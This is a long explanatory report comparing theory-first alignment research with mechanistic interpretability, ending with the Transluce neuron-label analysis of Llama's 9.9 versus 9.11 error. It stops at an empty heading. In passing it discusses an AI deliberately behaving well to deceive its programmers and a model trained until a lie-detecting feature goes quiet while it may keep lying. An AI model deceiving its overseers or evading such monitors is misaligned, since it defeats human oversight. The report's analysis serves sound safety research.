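# Would theory-first alignment researchers accept interpretability findings as principled understanding?

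## The two research traditions and their basic terms

AI alignment is the technical problem of getting highly capable AI systems to act as their builders intend, including in situations the builders never considered. Two research traditions approach this problem differently. Theory-first researchers hold that nobody can engineer alignment reliably without a general theory of minds, agency or explanation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers start with an already trained network and try to explain its behaviour by the causal mechanisms inside it. Would theory-first researchers, by their own standards, accept any of the many interpretability findings as principled understanding, meaning an account that explains a whole class of systems from general reasons and predicts new cases in advance?

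The question arises because nobody designs the inner workings of a modern AI system. Developers design a training process, and the network learns its capabilities from data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, notes that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

### The first critical try

Much of the demand for theory comes from the claim that alignment has to work the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of obstacles he posted in 2022, he argued that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable enough to kill everybody if its goals are wrong, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn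 from it. He granted that engineers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but argued that those lessons may not carry over. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, so some problems, such as a system deliberately behaving well to deceive its programmers, will appear only at the dangerous level.

Yudkowsky returned to this point in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). His main engineering example is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly and could test the probe in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven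 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argued that the gap between testing and use is far wider for superintelligence, because any experiment humanity survives is on a system too weak to defeat it, and a system that reasons correctly will know it is too weak. He compared this to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by watching what they do with ten dollars.

Joe Carlsmith had already challenged the argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), pointing out that nobody can learn from failure with any existential risk. This is true even of a small science experiment next to a supervolcano, which should worry no one if the chance of an eruption is negligible. People also sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, after learning enough in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one. So the lack of a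 second try is alarming only if safe experiments on AI cannot teach us enough.

Theory-first researchers disagree with each other about that separate claim. Paul Christiano, whom a commenter quotes under *Irretrievability*, expects researchers to learn a great deal about alignment by running experiments and learning from their mistakes. Other commenters replied that Yudkowsky never denied this, and that the dispute is over whether researchers can learn enough this way, not whether they can learn anything. That seems a fair reading of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. The remaining disagreement is over how much carries over from safe systems to dangerous ones, and neither essay has numbers that would settle it.

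The kind of explanation matters when researchers need to predict cases they haven't tested. If a team correctly describes one network on all the inputs it tried, that description gives no reason to expect anything in particular of the next network, or of the same network in a situation that nobody could safely stage. If the team also knows why any network trained that way must work like that, it has grounds for a prediction, as long as those reasons apply. Yudkowsky compares researchers without such reasons to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of observations and working recipes but did not know which new recipes would work or why. He offers metallurgy before the twentieth century as a politer comparison but thinks alchemy is more accurate.

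### Who the theory-first researchers are

Theory-first alignment researchers agree that a theory is missing but disagree on what that theory should be about.

At MIRI, Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, want to understand how a mind that plans and pursues goals works, so that they can predict what a much stronger one would do. Their approach puts theory first but does not rely on it alone. Yudkowsky says he never proposed to get everything right from pure theory, and that mathematics cannot, even in principle, prove an AI safe. He angrily rejects the common description of their work as a plan to prove an AI safe on paper.

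Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents, goals and concepts are, independent of any particular AI design. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski did this work at MIRI for years. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski describes his main programme, "tiling agents", which is the study of when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve some property that matters for safety. The hard part is trusting the successor, which may be smarter than the agent that builds it. The builder then cannot work out in detail what the successor will do, so it has to rely on general grounds for trust, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Demski also describes the problem more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another, and people facing an advanced AI are in the same position as the builder. He thinks the bottleneck in AI safety is confusion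 about the concepts involved, including human values. If he is right, a complete wiring diagram of a present-day network could still leave that confusion unresolved.

John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural abstraction, the idea that different minds in the same world tend to settle on the same concepts. The theory team of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded and where Jacob Hilton works, wants a formal account of what it takes to explain a network's behaviour, precise enough for a computer to use. Both groups' work is closer to interpretability than MIRI's is, because trained networks are a natural place to test theories of concepts or explanations. Theory-first researchers are therefore unlikely to share a single verdict on any finding. A result about how networks represent the world could matter a great deal to Wentworth and Lorell but have little bearing on Demski's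 problem.

### MIRI's turn to public advocacy

MIRI no longer does much of the research it is known for. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounted its history in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved to more engineering-heavy research directions, but at the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

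MIRI then spent two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon gave two main reasons. First, MIRI had less hope of a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected. Second, politicians and the public were more receptive to talk of extinction than anyone at MIRI had foreseen. By April 2024, MIRI was calling public communication and policy change its "new top priority" in its newsletter.

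As part of this change, MIRI announced in June 2024 that Garrabrant and his colleagues on the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about such work producing significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. Demski said MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no grant yet, but he planned to continue the same research. By late 2025 MIRI had a communications team of roughly seven, including Yudkowsky and Soares, a governance team, and "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

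A reader of the June 2024 newsletter asked why MIRI would not keep sponsoring the research that a pause is meant to allow time for. It is a good question, especially since MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity's understanding of the relevant phenomena "has drastically changed". According to a footnote in the strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares think that people at their present level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. This only partly answers the question, since those smarter successors would presumably welcome some groundwork. MIRI lost hope that the theory would arrive in time, but it still thought that somebody needed one.

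### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layer after layer of arithmetic, until the last layer produces a score for every possible next word. The simplest unit in a layer is a neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a factor of its own, adds up the products, and often replaces a negative total by zero. For two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two factors, w₁ and w₂:

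output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −2, the inputs 1 and 1 give an output of 1. The inputs 1 and 2 give a total of −1, so the output is 0.

The factors are the network's **weights**, which make up most of what researchers call its parameters. Training sets the weights through a very long series of small corrections, and they normally stay fixed while the network is in use. The **activations** are the numbers produced during the calculation, such as the 1 and the 0 above, and they are different for every input. Anyone with access to the network can read both kinds of number exactly, but working out what they mean is a separate problem. Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that interpretability researchers mostly study activations, which is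 a way of asking what an AI is thinking. They connect the parameters with the harder question of why it is thinking that.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. If a test fails, the researcher has to improve the hypothesis or decompose the network differently. Decomposing a network into individual neurons works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for **features**, which are patterns of activity that they take to represent one concept or property and that may be spread over many neurons. A **circuit** is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. Both definitions leave room for judgement, since someone has to decide that a pattern represents a concept.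 Researchers also disagree about whether neurons, features or something else are the right units of description.

An **intervention** tests such a judgement by changing a value inside the network and observing the effect on the output. In an invented example, a language model completes "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima" and "The capital of Kenya is" with "Nairobi". A researcher suspects that one component in a middle layer carries the information about which country the sentence concerns. She runs the Kenya sentence and records that component's activations. Then she runs the Peru sentence and replaces the component's activations with the recorded ones, leaving everything else alone. The model now answers "Nairobi". When she does the same with a neighbouring component, it still answers "Lima".

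The swap is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that later parts of the network use the difference in the component between the two sentences. But the component might encode the finished answer, "Nairobi", rather than the country. To test this, she pastes the same recorded numbers into a run of "The currency of Peru is the", which the model normally completes with "sol". If the model now outputs "shilling", that supports the country hypothesis, because a component that encoded only "Nairobi" would not produce that answer. She still does not know what else the component does, whether the result holds for other sentences or other models, or why training produced such a component, which is the question theory-first researchers care about most.

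### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about interpretability slide between three questions: whether a finding counts as understanding, whether it is enough for alignment, and whether the research is worth funding. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, someone could understand a tiny network completely and be no nearer to aligning a powerful one, and a crude method for catching misbehaviour could be well worth funding even if nobody knows why it works.

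In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that interpretability has given researchers less than a thousandth of the understanding that the engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue had of their own program, though they admit they did not calculate this figure. They say that understanding what an AI is thinking would help enormously with alignment but would not fully solve it, because being able to read a mind does not enable anyone to shape it as they want. They once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability and would do so again today. Part of their reason is that grantmakers can tell good interpretability work from bad more easily than they can with MIRI's own kind of work, a reason that does not depend on how deep the findings go.

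Other people mostly dispute how much money and effort interpretability deserves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that finding out how models operate seems "a task of overriding importance". AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues the opposite on the grounds that years of work have given no insight into AI behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a low opinion of the understanding gained so far, but they do not conclude from this that the research deserves less funding.

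Whether a theory-first researcher would accept a finding as principled depends only on whether it provides understanding, and the two traditions start from different definitions of that term. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as more precise control. The researcher with the Peru sentence arguably meets this definition already, because she used a mechanism to control an answer. A theory-first researcher can agree that her swap worked and was worth funding, and still say that nobody yet understands the network. The same review also asks what new "laws of nature governing the mechanisms of minds" such work might uncover, so some interpretability researchers want general theory too.

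## What theory-first researchers ask of an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding by what researchers can do with it, such as predicting or controlling a network. MIRI first wants people to be able to think clearly about the subject at all, and it calls getting to that point "deconfusion".

Soares explained the term in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post that several MIRI staff wrote together and published under his name. Being deconfused about a topic means being able to think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, he recalls wondering at age ten how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians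 had worked out, even though he was a worse mathematician than the best of 1700.

He also tells the story of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed the same intuitions in three lines of mathematics. If interpretability is at Faraday's stage, its findings could be correct and valuable even though no one has yet expressed them as a concise mathematical theory.

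### The rocket analogy

Soares points readers to *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky in which people have aeroplanes but not calculus or Newtonian mechanics, and want to go to the Moon. Alfonso thinks the pilot should aim at the Moon and adjust on the way. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, answers that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky.

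Beth imagines a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere and asks at what angle and speed a cannonball would have to be fired to circle it forever without hitting the ground. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, and she agrees. But she argues that anybody who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannon problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She calls it the "tiling positions" problem, after MIRI's work on tiling agents. An agent that perfectly preserves its goals through endless rewrites is similarly unrealistic, and MIRI studied it for the same reason.

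Beth does not expect mathematics to guarantee a landing. A theorem about a rocket in a vacuum would only show that the basic idea is sound, and the engineers would still have to add steering jets. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* goes further and argues that Newtonian mechanics would have been very useful for reaching the Moon but nowhere near sufficient, because many other problems remained. The analogy also has a weakness that matters more here. Readers know that Beth's world has simple laws of motion to discover, but nobody knows whether minds have anything comparable.

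In 2018 MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimization, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", to replace gradient descent, the method of small corrections that trains today's networks. It did not expect to find its theory by taking trained networks apart. Its staff wrote software to test their intuitions, without trying to match ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency, and kept the technical details private. Soares wanted to start again because he thought a highly capable system built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made great progress on robustness. At the end of 2020 he said this engineering push had largely failed.

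### Six tests for an explanation

The six tests here come from separate writings by Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth. The names and grouping are this report's. None of the three has said that a finding must pass all six, and no theory-first researcher has published a checklist for deciding when an explanation of a network is good enough.

- Completeness: does the explanation cover everything that the parts do?
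- Right level: does it describe the working parts, rather than what those parts are made of?
- Discovered units: did the researchers find the natural parts of the system, or just pick parts that were easy to measure?
- Generality: does it predict new cases in advance?
- Robustness: do its definitions still hold when something pushes hard against them?
- Relevance to agency: does it bear on goals, concepts or agents?

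### Completeness and the right level

The standard for a complete explanation is how well the engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue understood their program. On their *If Anyone Builds It* page about what experts understand, Yudkowsky and Soares write that these engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant, including the numbers it produced while running. The engineers also knew that each number meant nothing else, and could predict with some confidence how changing it would change the program's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with biochemists who think a protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease. The researcher who swapped Kenya for Peru is closer to the biochemists, because she found one thing that her component does and cannot rule out that it does other things.

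This is a very strict test. Deep Blue's engineers chose what each number would mean, and nobody does that for a trained network or a living thing. Most people would say that biologists understand how a heart pumps blood, even though biologists don't know everything that each molecule in it does. So it makes more sense to treat completeness as a matter of degree, based on how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for.

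A complete explanation is of little use if it is at the wrong level. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner while a single shaft drives both. If you ask how it works and somebody starts to explain quantum fields, you are right to roll your eyes. The physics is true and in principle determines everything the differential does, but you wanted to know about the gears.

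A neural network's weights are a complete explanation of its behaviour, but at too low a level. Anyone who has them can work out the output for any input, and will still be perplexed when the AI does something its developers neither expected nor intended. A higher-level explanation can also be at the wrong level. In another of Soares's comparisons, somebody studies a computer's memory without knowing about the program's source code. They correctly work out how the machine caches data and recognise common structures such as the stack and the heap, but they still don't understand the program.

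The right level of explanation depends on the question. A mechanic and a metallurgist want to know different things about the same gear. Yudkowsky and Soares want to know why an AI does what it does, especially when its behavior surprises its makers, so an explanation has to be at a level that answers that question.

### Discovered units

Wentworth's rule is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is the set of parts into which somebody divides a system. In *The Plan* (2023), his yearly account of his research strategy, he adapts an example from a conversation about large organisations. A manager splits a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, and decides that they only need to consult each other about office space. The widget testers propose clearing away all the rocks and installing a resonator that will shake the whole building. Neither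 proposal affects the budget for office space, so the manager approves both without asking the rock team. The work itself, rather than the manager's plan, determines which tasks people can do separately.

Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers make the same mistake when they treat neurons, directions in activation space, or simple components of the weight matrices as the natural units of representation. In each case they have picked something because it is easy to measure, though some of these choices are probably better than others. When a unit responds to several unrelated things, he takes that as a symptom of a bad choice. He warns that inexperienced theorists mostly go wrong in a similar way, by making up an ad hoc mathematical definition and building on it.

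A poor choice of units can make a system look too complicated to understand. Suppose somebody tries to represent a network as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. They find that the tree would have to be enormous and conclude that no human will ever understand the network. Wentworth answers that they chose an ontology without doing the work to discover one.

Wentworth may be right, but his answer lets him blame any failure to find a simple explanation on the choice of units, so no single failure could count against his view. Before the rule can serve as a test that findings pass or fail, someone needs a way to identify the natural units without first seeing which ones give tidy results. Wentworth agrees that this method is missing, and finding it is a central aim of his research.

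### Generality

According to a paraphrase of a conversation with him, Soares complained that nobody has been able to predict AI systems' specific capabilities or the specific exploits that work against them. His *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) describes what better understanding would look like. Researchers would hand-write small programs that do parts of what trained systems do and that nobody previously knew how to write. They would identify strange exploits and edge cases in advance. Eventually, several teams with those abilities would have competing models of how AI minds will work at larger scales and could compare their predictions.

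All of these go beyond the network the researcher has already studied, so generality is a separate demand from completeness, and in some ways an easier one. Soares has also pointed out that engineers can build an aeroplane without understanding everything about a bird. Birds are complicated, but the principles of flight are compact, and people who know them can build machines that carry much more than any bird. A finding could therefore leave most of a network unexplained and still pass this test, if it identified a principle that held for other networks.

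Soares does not think successful predictions would make a theory safe to rely on. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions in many domains, but it would fail anyone who used it to send a payload to a very distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. But this argument is about whether a theory is enough for alignment. Newtonian mechanics is still a clear example of principled understanding, so an interpretability finding should not have to meet a higher standard to qualify.

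### Robustness under optimization pressure

Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* begins from Goodhart's law, the claim that a stand-in for what people want stops being a good one when they optimise hard for it. In the usual story, planners tell a Soviet factory to make as many nails as possible, and it makes huge numbers of tiny useless ones. When they reward total weight instead, it makes a few big lumps of steel.

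Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure must eventually fail like this. He gives an example from secure electronics. Engineers worry that a device leaks information by radio, so they make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An eavesdropper can still recover information by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had instead achieved zero mutual information, no eavesdropper could have recovered any, however clever.

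A small example with numbers shows the difference. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². The covariance of X and Y, which is the quantity behind correlation, is the average of XY minus the average of X times the average of Y:

average of X = (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0

average of Y = (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3

average of XY = average of X³ = (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0

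covariance = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0

An engineer who checks only the correlation will therefore approve the device. But the eavesdropper learns a lot from Y, because X must be 0 if Y is 0, and either −1 or 1 if Y is 1.

Mutual information measures how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Three equally likely values carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. After the eavesdropper sees Y, there is no uncertainty left one time in three, and one bit left (a coin flip between −1 and 1) two times in three:

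uncertainty left = 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.667 bits

mutual information ≈ 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.918 bits

The eavesdropper gets more than half of the available information from a leak that the first test measured as zero. Covariance measures only the linear relationship between two signals. Mutual information is zero only if the signals have no statistical relationship, in which case the eavesdropper can learn nothing about one from the other.

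Wentworth calls a definition like this the "True Name" of a concept, meaning a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under a lot of optimization pressure. To confirm that they have found one, researchers should show, by proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. He has agreed that surviving pressure may be a sign of a True Name rather than what defines one.

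Readers objected that nobody can ever confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless as long as they stay small everywhere. Suppose somebody maximises a stand-in u′ that is never more than ε away from the true value u. Let a be the option that scores best on u′, and b the option that is truly best. Then:

u(a) ≥ u′(a) − ε ≥ u′(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

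The middle step holds because a scores at least as well as b on u′. If the stand-in is off by at most 1 point on a 100-point scale, the chosen option is at most 2 points worse than the best one. Now suppose the stand-in is that accurate on every option except a strange one, which is worth 45 points but scores 95. If the best ordinary option is worth 90, anyone who maximises the stand-in will pick the strange one and lose half the value. Maximising a measure that is accurate on nearly every option can therefore lead to a much worse choice than maximising one that is slightly wrong on all of them.

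Suppose researchers find a feature that is active whenever a model lies in their examples, and a developer then trains the model until the feature stays inactive. The model may have stopped lying, or it may now lie without activating the feature. The researchers cannot tell which from their original examples, because the training has changed the model. To pass Wentworth's robustness test, they would need a reason why any lie must activate the feature.

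### Relevance to agency

Wentworth writes that people who look for True Names in alignment soon end up working on the components of agency: optimization, goals, world models, abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness. Embeddedness means that an agent is part of the world it acts on. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment and had a complete model of it. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant survey the problems that arise when these assumptions fail. A real agent's model has to fit inside the world it describes. The agent also has to reason about itself as a physical thing, with parts that can change and may work against one another.

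An explanation can pass the completeness test and be almost no help in understanding any of this. Deep Blue is an example. Soares wrote in 2018 that Deep Blue reasons only about an abstract environment much simpler than the whole world, which is one reason nobody needs to fear it taking over. He thinks some alignment difficulties begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but he could not say exactly what that means. Why do a hunter-gatherer's confused thoughts about a forest full of spirits count as a representation of reality, when a chessboard does not? A finding that helped answer this would be highly relevant, even if it came from a small network.

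This test is the vaguest of the six, because theory-first researchers have not defined its terms to their own satisfaction. Soares admits he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense if pushed to explain "optimization" or "aiming". One commenter on his 2023 essay had talked with him for over 100 hours in the previous year and still wanted to know what "caring about outcomes" means in terms a computer scientist could use. Until somebody answers that, judgements of relevance will depend heavily on who makes them.

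Some researchers would hardly need interpretability findings, even relevant ones. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, compares the field to computer science in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). Computation is the same whatever the computer is made of, so a good definition of it can support much theory without constant checks against physical machines. He believes that decades of living and intensive discussion with other researchers have given him enough real-world information about agents. If he is right, a new result about a trained network will rarely change the theory. Critics reply that agent foundations has yet to make testable predictions about current systems, so they doubt that its idealised models describe those systems at all.

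### Where MIRI and Wentworth differ

Soares wants a science of minds. Like Yudkowsky, he doubts that safe tests alone will show how an AI behaves once it could really overpower its developers. With a theory of cognition, researchers might be able to predict what state the AI's mind would enter at that point and learn how to produce a similar state safely. Soares calls mechanistic interpretability "an important foundation stone" that could play a role in such a future science.

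Wentworth wants a theory of concepts, and one of its main uses would be to make interpretability work. In the plan he considers most hopeful, researchers find a concept inside an AI that would make a good target, then rewrite the AI's internals so that it pursues that target. To do this, they must translate reliably between the network's concepts and human ones. He hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside any system shaped by training or evolution tend to match the natural divisions of its environment. Natural latents, the mathematical objects that he and Lorell study, are meant to describe those divisions. With such a theorem, interpretability researchers would know which units to look for and why they can rely on them. Findings from trained networks would also help to check the theory, so Wentworth has more use for them than Altair does.

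Soares and Wentworth also expect to find different things inside a network. Soares thinks most complicated processes work for reasons that are "fascinating, complex, and kinda horrifying". He gives the example of old software that runs on decades of hacks and coincidences, and expects trained networks to be similar, though he allows some chance that they are elegant. Wentworth used to think the world is endlessly complicated at every scale, but changed his mind. One of his reasons is that gas molecules in a container collide so chaotically that, given even slight uncertainty about their positions, soon only their total energy is useful for prediction. Any mind that is not all-knowing, human or artificial, therefore has reason to summarise the gas in the same way.

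These expectations affect what each researcher would ask of a finding. Wentworth accepts approximate explanations if they are robust, so he doesn't need an account of every number. Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue to show how far interpretability has to go, so a large unexplained remainder is more worrying on their view. A clean structure that recurred across many networks would fit what Wentworth already expects. Soares would probably welcome it too, since he believes there are principles to find, but he would want to know what the rest of the network was doing.

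### Did the Wright brothers need a theory?

Soares opened his 2023 essay by saying that AI "used to be a science". He argued that researchers were at least trying to develop a theory of cognition when AI barely worked, and that most of the field has since stopped trying. One reader replied that this was like saying aerodynamics was a science until people started building planes.

Another commenter on *AI as a science* developed the objection by imagining a theorist of the Wright brothers' time who dismissed their experiments as kite flying that could teach nothing about real aeroplanes. The brothers had found that much of the published aerodynamic data they first relied on was wrong. In the winter of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested over two hundred wings and wing sections. They used their measurements to design the 1902 glider, which flew over 650 feet and was the first aircraft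 with active control of roll, pitch and yaw. By the end of that year they had made over a thousand glides.

The commenter thinks the underlying dispute is about how far people can trust a complex system they cannot analyse piece by piece. Soares treats neural networks as fragile, like an airliner that fails if you remove a few parts. The commenter thinks they are fairly sturdy, and points out that when researchers disable part of a network, later parts often correct the error without retraining.

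A commenter who was explaining Soares's position answered that AI developers are not in the Wright brothers' situation, because the field has no way, even an inelegant one, to predict or explain how particular systems do what they do. The commenter compared machine learning to ancient cooking and medicine, which had shallow rules and facts, some of them useful. In this account, Soares was not praising the old research programme, which was "failed science", but what replaced it does not attempt science outside a few small areas. People can also invent technology that works on something they don't understand, so a useful device that connects to the brain would not show that anyone understands how the brain works.

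The history of the Wright brothers gives some support to both sides. They had no theory good enough to guide them, but they did more than tinker. They measured parts separately and used the results to design a machine that nobody had flown before, so their method passes at least a modest version of the generality test. Interpretability researchers could make progress in the same way, using careful measurements to predict new cases before anybody can explain why the predictions work. But the brothers could test each prediction in a glider, crash, and try again. If Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try is right, AI developers will not be able to do that when it matters most, so they will need reasons to believe that their measurements still apply.

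Wentworth concedes that engineers sometimes find a sound method before anyone has a theory of it. People could see that the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key only once, was secure long before anyone could prove it. But they also trusted other ciphers that turned out to be insecure, often with disastrous results. Without the mathematics, they had no dependable way to tell in advance which ciphers were secure.

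## The 9.9 and 9.11 demonstration and MIRI's verdict

Yudkowsky has described in some detail his reaction to one interpretability result, a late 2024 demonstration by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. People online had been sharing the question "Which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11?" Many language models answered 9.11 and defended that answer when asked to explain it. Transluce examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model with publicly available weights, to find out why it made the same mistake.

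### How Transluce labelled the neurons

The demonstration relied on a catalogue of English labels for every neuron in Llama, which Choi, Huang and colleagues built for *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Llama has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. The team ran a huge collection of chatbot conversations and web pages through the model and kept the excerpts on which each neuron was most active. Neurons can have strongly negative values as well as positive ones, so each needed two sets of excerpts. A second language model, trained for the job, then processed 10 to 20 excerpts at a time and described what they had in common, producing 25 candidate descriptions.

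To choose between candidate descriptions, the team gave each one to a third model along with a new piece of text, and the model predicted how active the neuron would be at each word. The description's score was the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For one neuron in the last layer, "mentions of stability, reliability" scored only 0.08, while a description of the neuron as responding to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

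The labels averaged 0.61, slightly better than the 0.55 for labels that people wrote by hand for a sample of neurons. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the guesses account for:

0.61² ≈ 0.37

So a label with an average score accounts for a little over a third of the variation in its neuron's activity. The test was also favourable, since it used 20 excerpts that strongly excited each neuron and only 5 random ones. Choi and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour sometimes depends on neurons that are only moderately active, and the labels may not describe what those neurons are doing. The method's great advantage is its price, about 4.6 cents per neuron or roughly $21,000 to label the whole model.

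Once the neurons had labels, the remaining work was quick. Transluce asked Llama the question, got the wrong answer, and looked up which neurons had been most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the most active had labels about the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. 9.11 comes after 9.9 if the numbers are read as dates or as Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, Llama answered correctly.

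A reader commenting on Transluce's founding letter described a similar repair, made with the lab's public tool. When asked how many r's are in "berry", Llama's output was none. The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. The output then changed to two. This is one anecdote, but it came from someone outside the lab.

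### Do Bible verses explain the mistake?

Suppressing neurons is an intervention, so the result is better evidence than the labels alone, and it shows that those neurons helped produce the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence that they did so by making Llama treat the numbers as dates or verses, because the labels are only partial descriptions. Researchers could test this by suppressing the same neurons and asking Llama which verse comes later, 9:9 or 9:11. If the explanation is right, Llama should get worse at that question. Suppressing the same number of unrelated neurons should not fix the original mistake.

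Other researchers have explained mistakes like this without mentioning the Bible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes them to the way models split text into pieces. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and then compares the last pieces, 11 and 9. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) argues that models store numbers digit by digit rather than as sizes. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers that differed in a single digit. It chose the wrong number 6% of the time when the units differed and 8% of the time when the hundreds differed. A model that stored sizes should make far fewer mistakes when the hundreds differ, because the numbers are further apart.

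Models may also contain information that their answers don't reflect. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) studied several small models that make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. A simple classifier could identify the larger number from a model's internal state with over 90% accuracy. This fits the Transluce result quite well. Suppressing neurons gave Llama no new information about decimals, so it must already have had what it needed to answer correctly.

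*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) is the closest thing to a rival study of the same mistake. Sandoval asked the same model to compare 9.8 and 9.11. Llama was always wrong when the question came in a "Q: … A:" format and always right in a plainer one. He traced the difference to attention, the part of each layer that moves information between words. When he copied the attention output of the tenth layer from a correct run into a failing one, Llama got the answer right, and the reverse swap made it go wrong. He also adjusted eight neurons that he suspected of causing the error, but this did not fix it. He had picked them by comparing prompt formats, not by their labels, so this was not an attempt to replicate Transluce's experiment.

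Sandoval's paper should be read with caution. Its main text reports that the "Q: … A:" format fails, but its appendix lists that format as the one that works. He also repeated his main tests a thousand times with the model set to always pick its highest-scoring next word, so the repeats add almost no evidence.

Sandoval's most useful result comes from five pairs of decimals he tried in the failing format. Llama was wrong about 9.8 and 9.11 and about 10.9 and 10.11, but right about 8.7 and 8.12, 3.4 and 3.25, and 7.85 and 7.9. A model that read these numbers as dates should also have got 8.12 and 3.25 wrong, since August 12 comes after August 7 and March 25 comes after March 4. A model that compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers should have failed on all five pairs. The September 11 attacks might make 9.11 a special case, but they can't explain the error on 10.11. If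 Sandoval's figures are sound, neither the date explanation nor the whole-number explanation predicts which pairs Llama gets wrong. So the demonstration does not clearly pass this very small version of the generality test.

### What Yudkowsky praised and what he withheld

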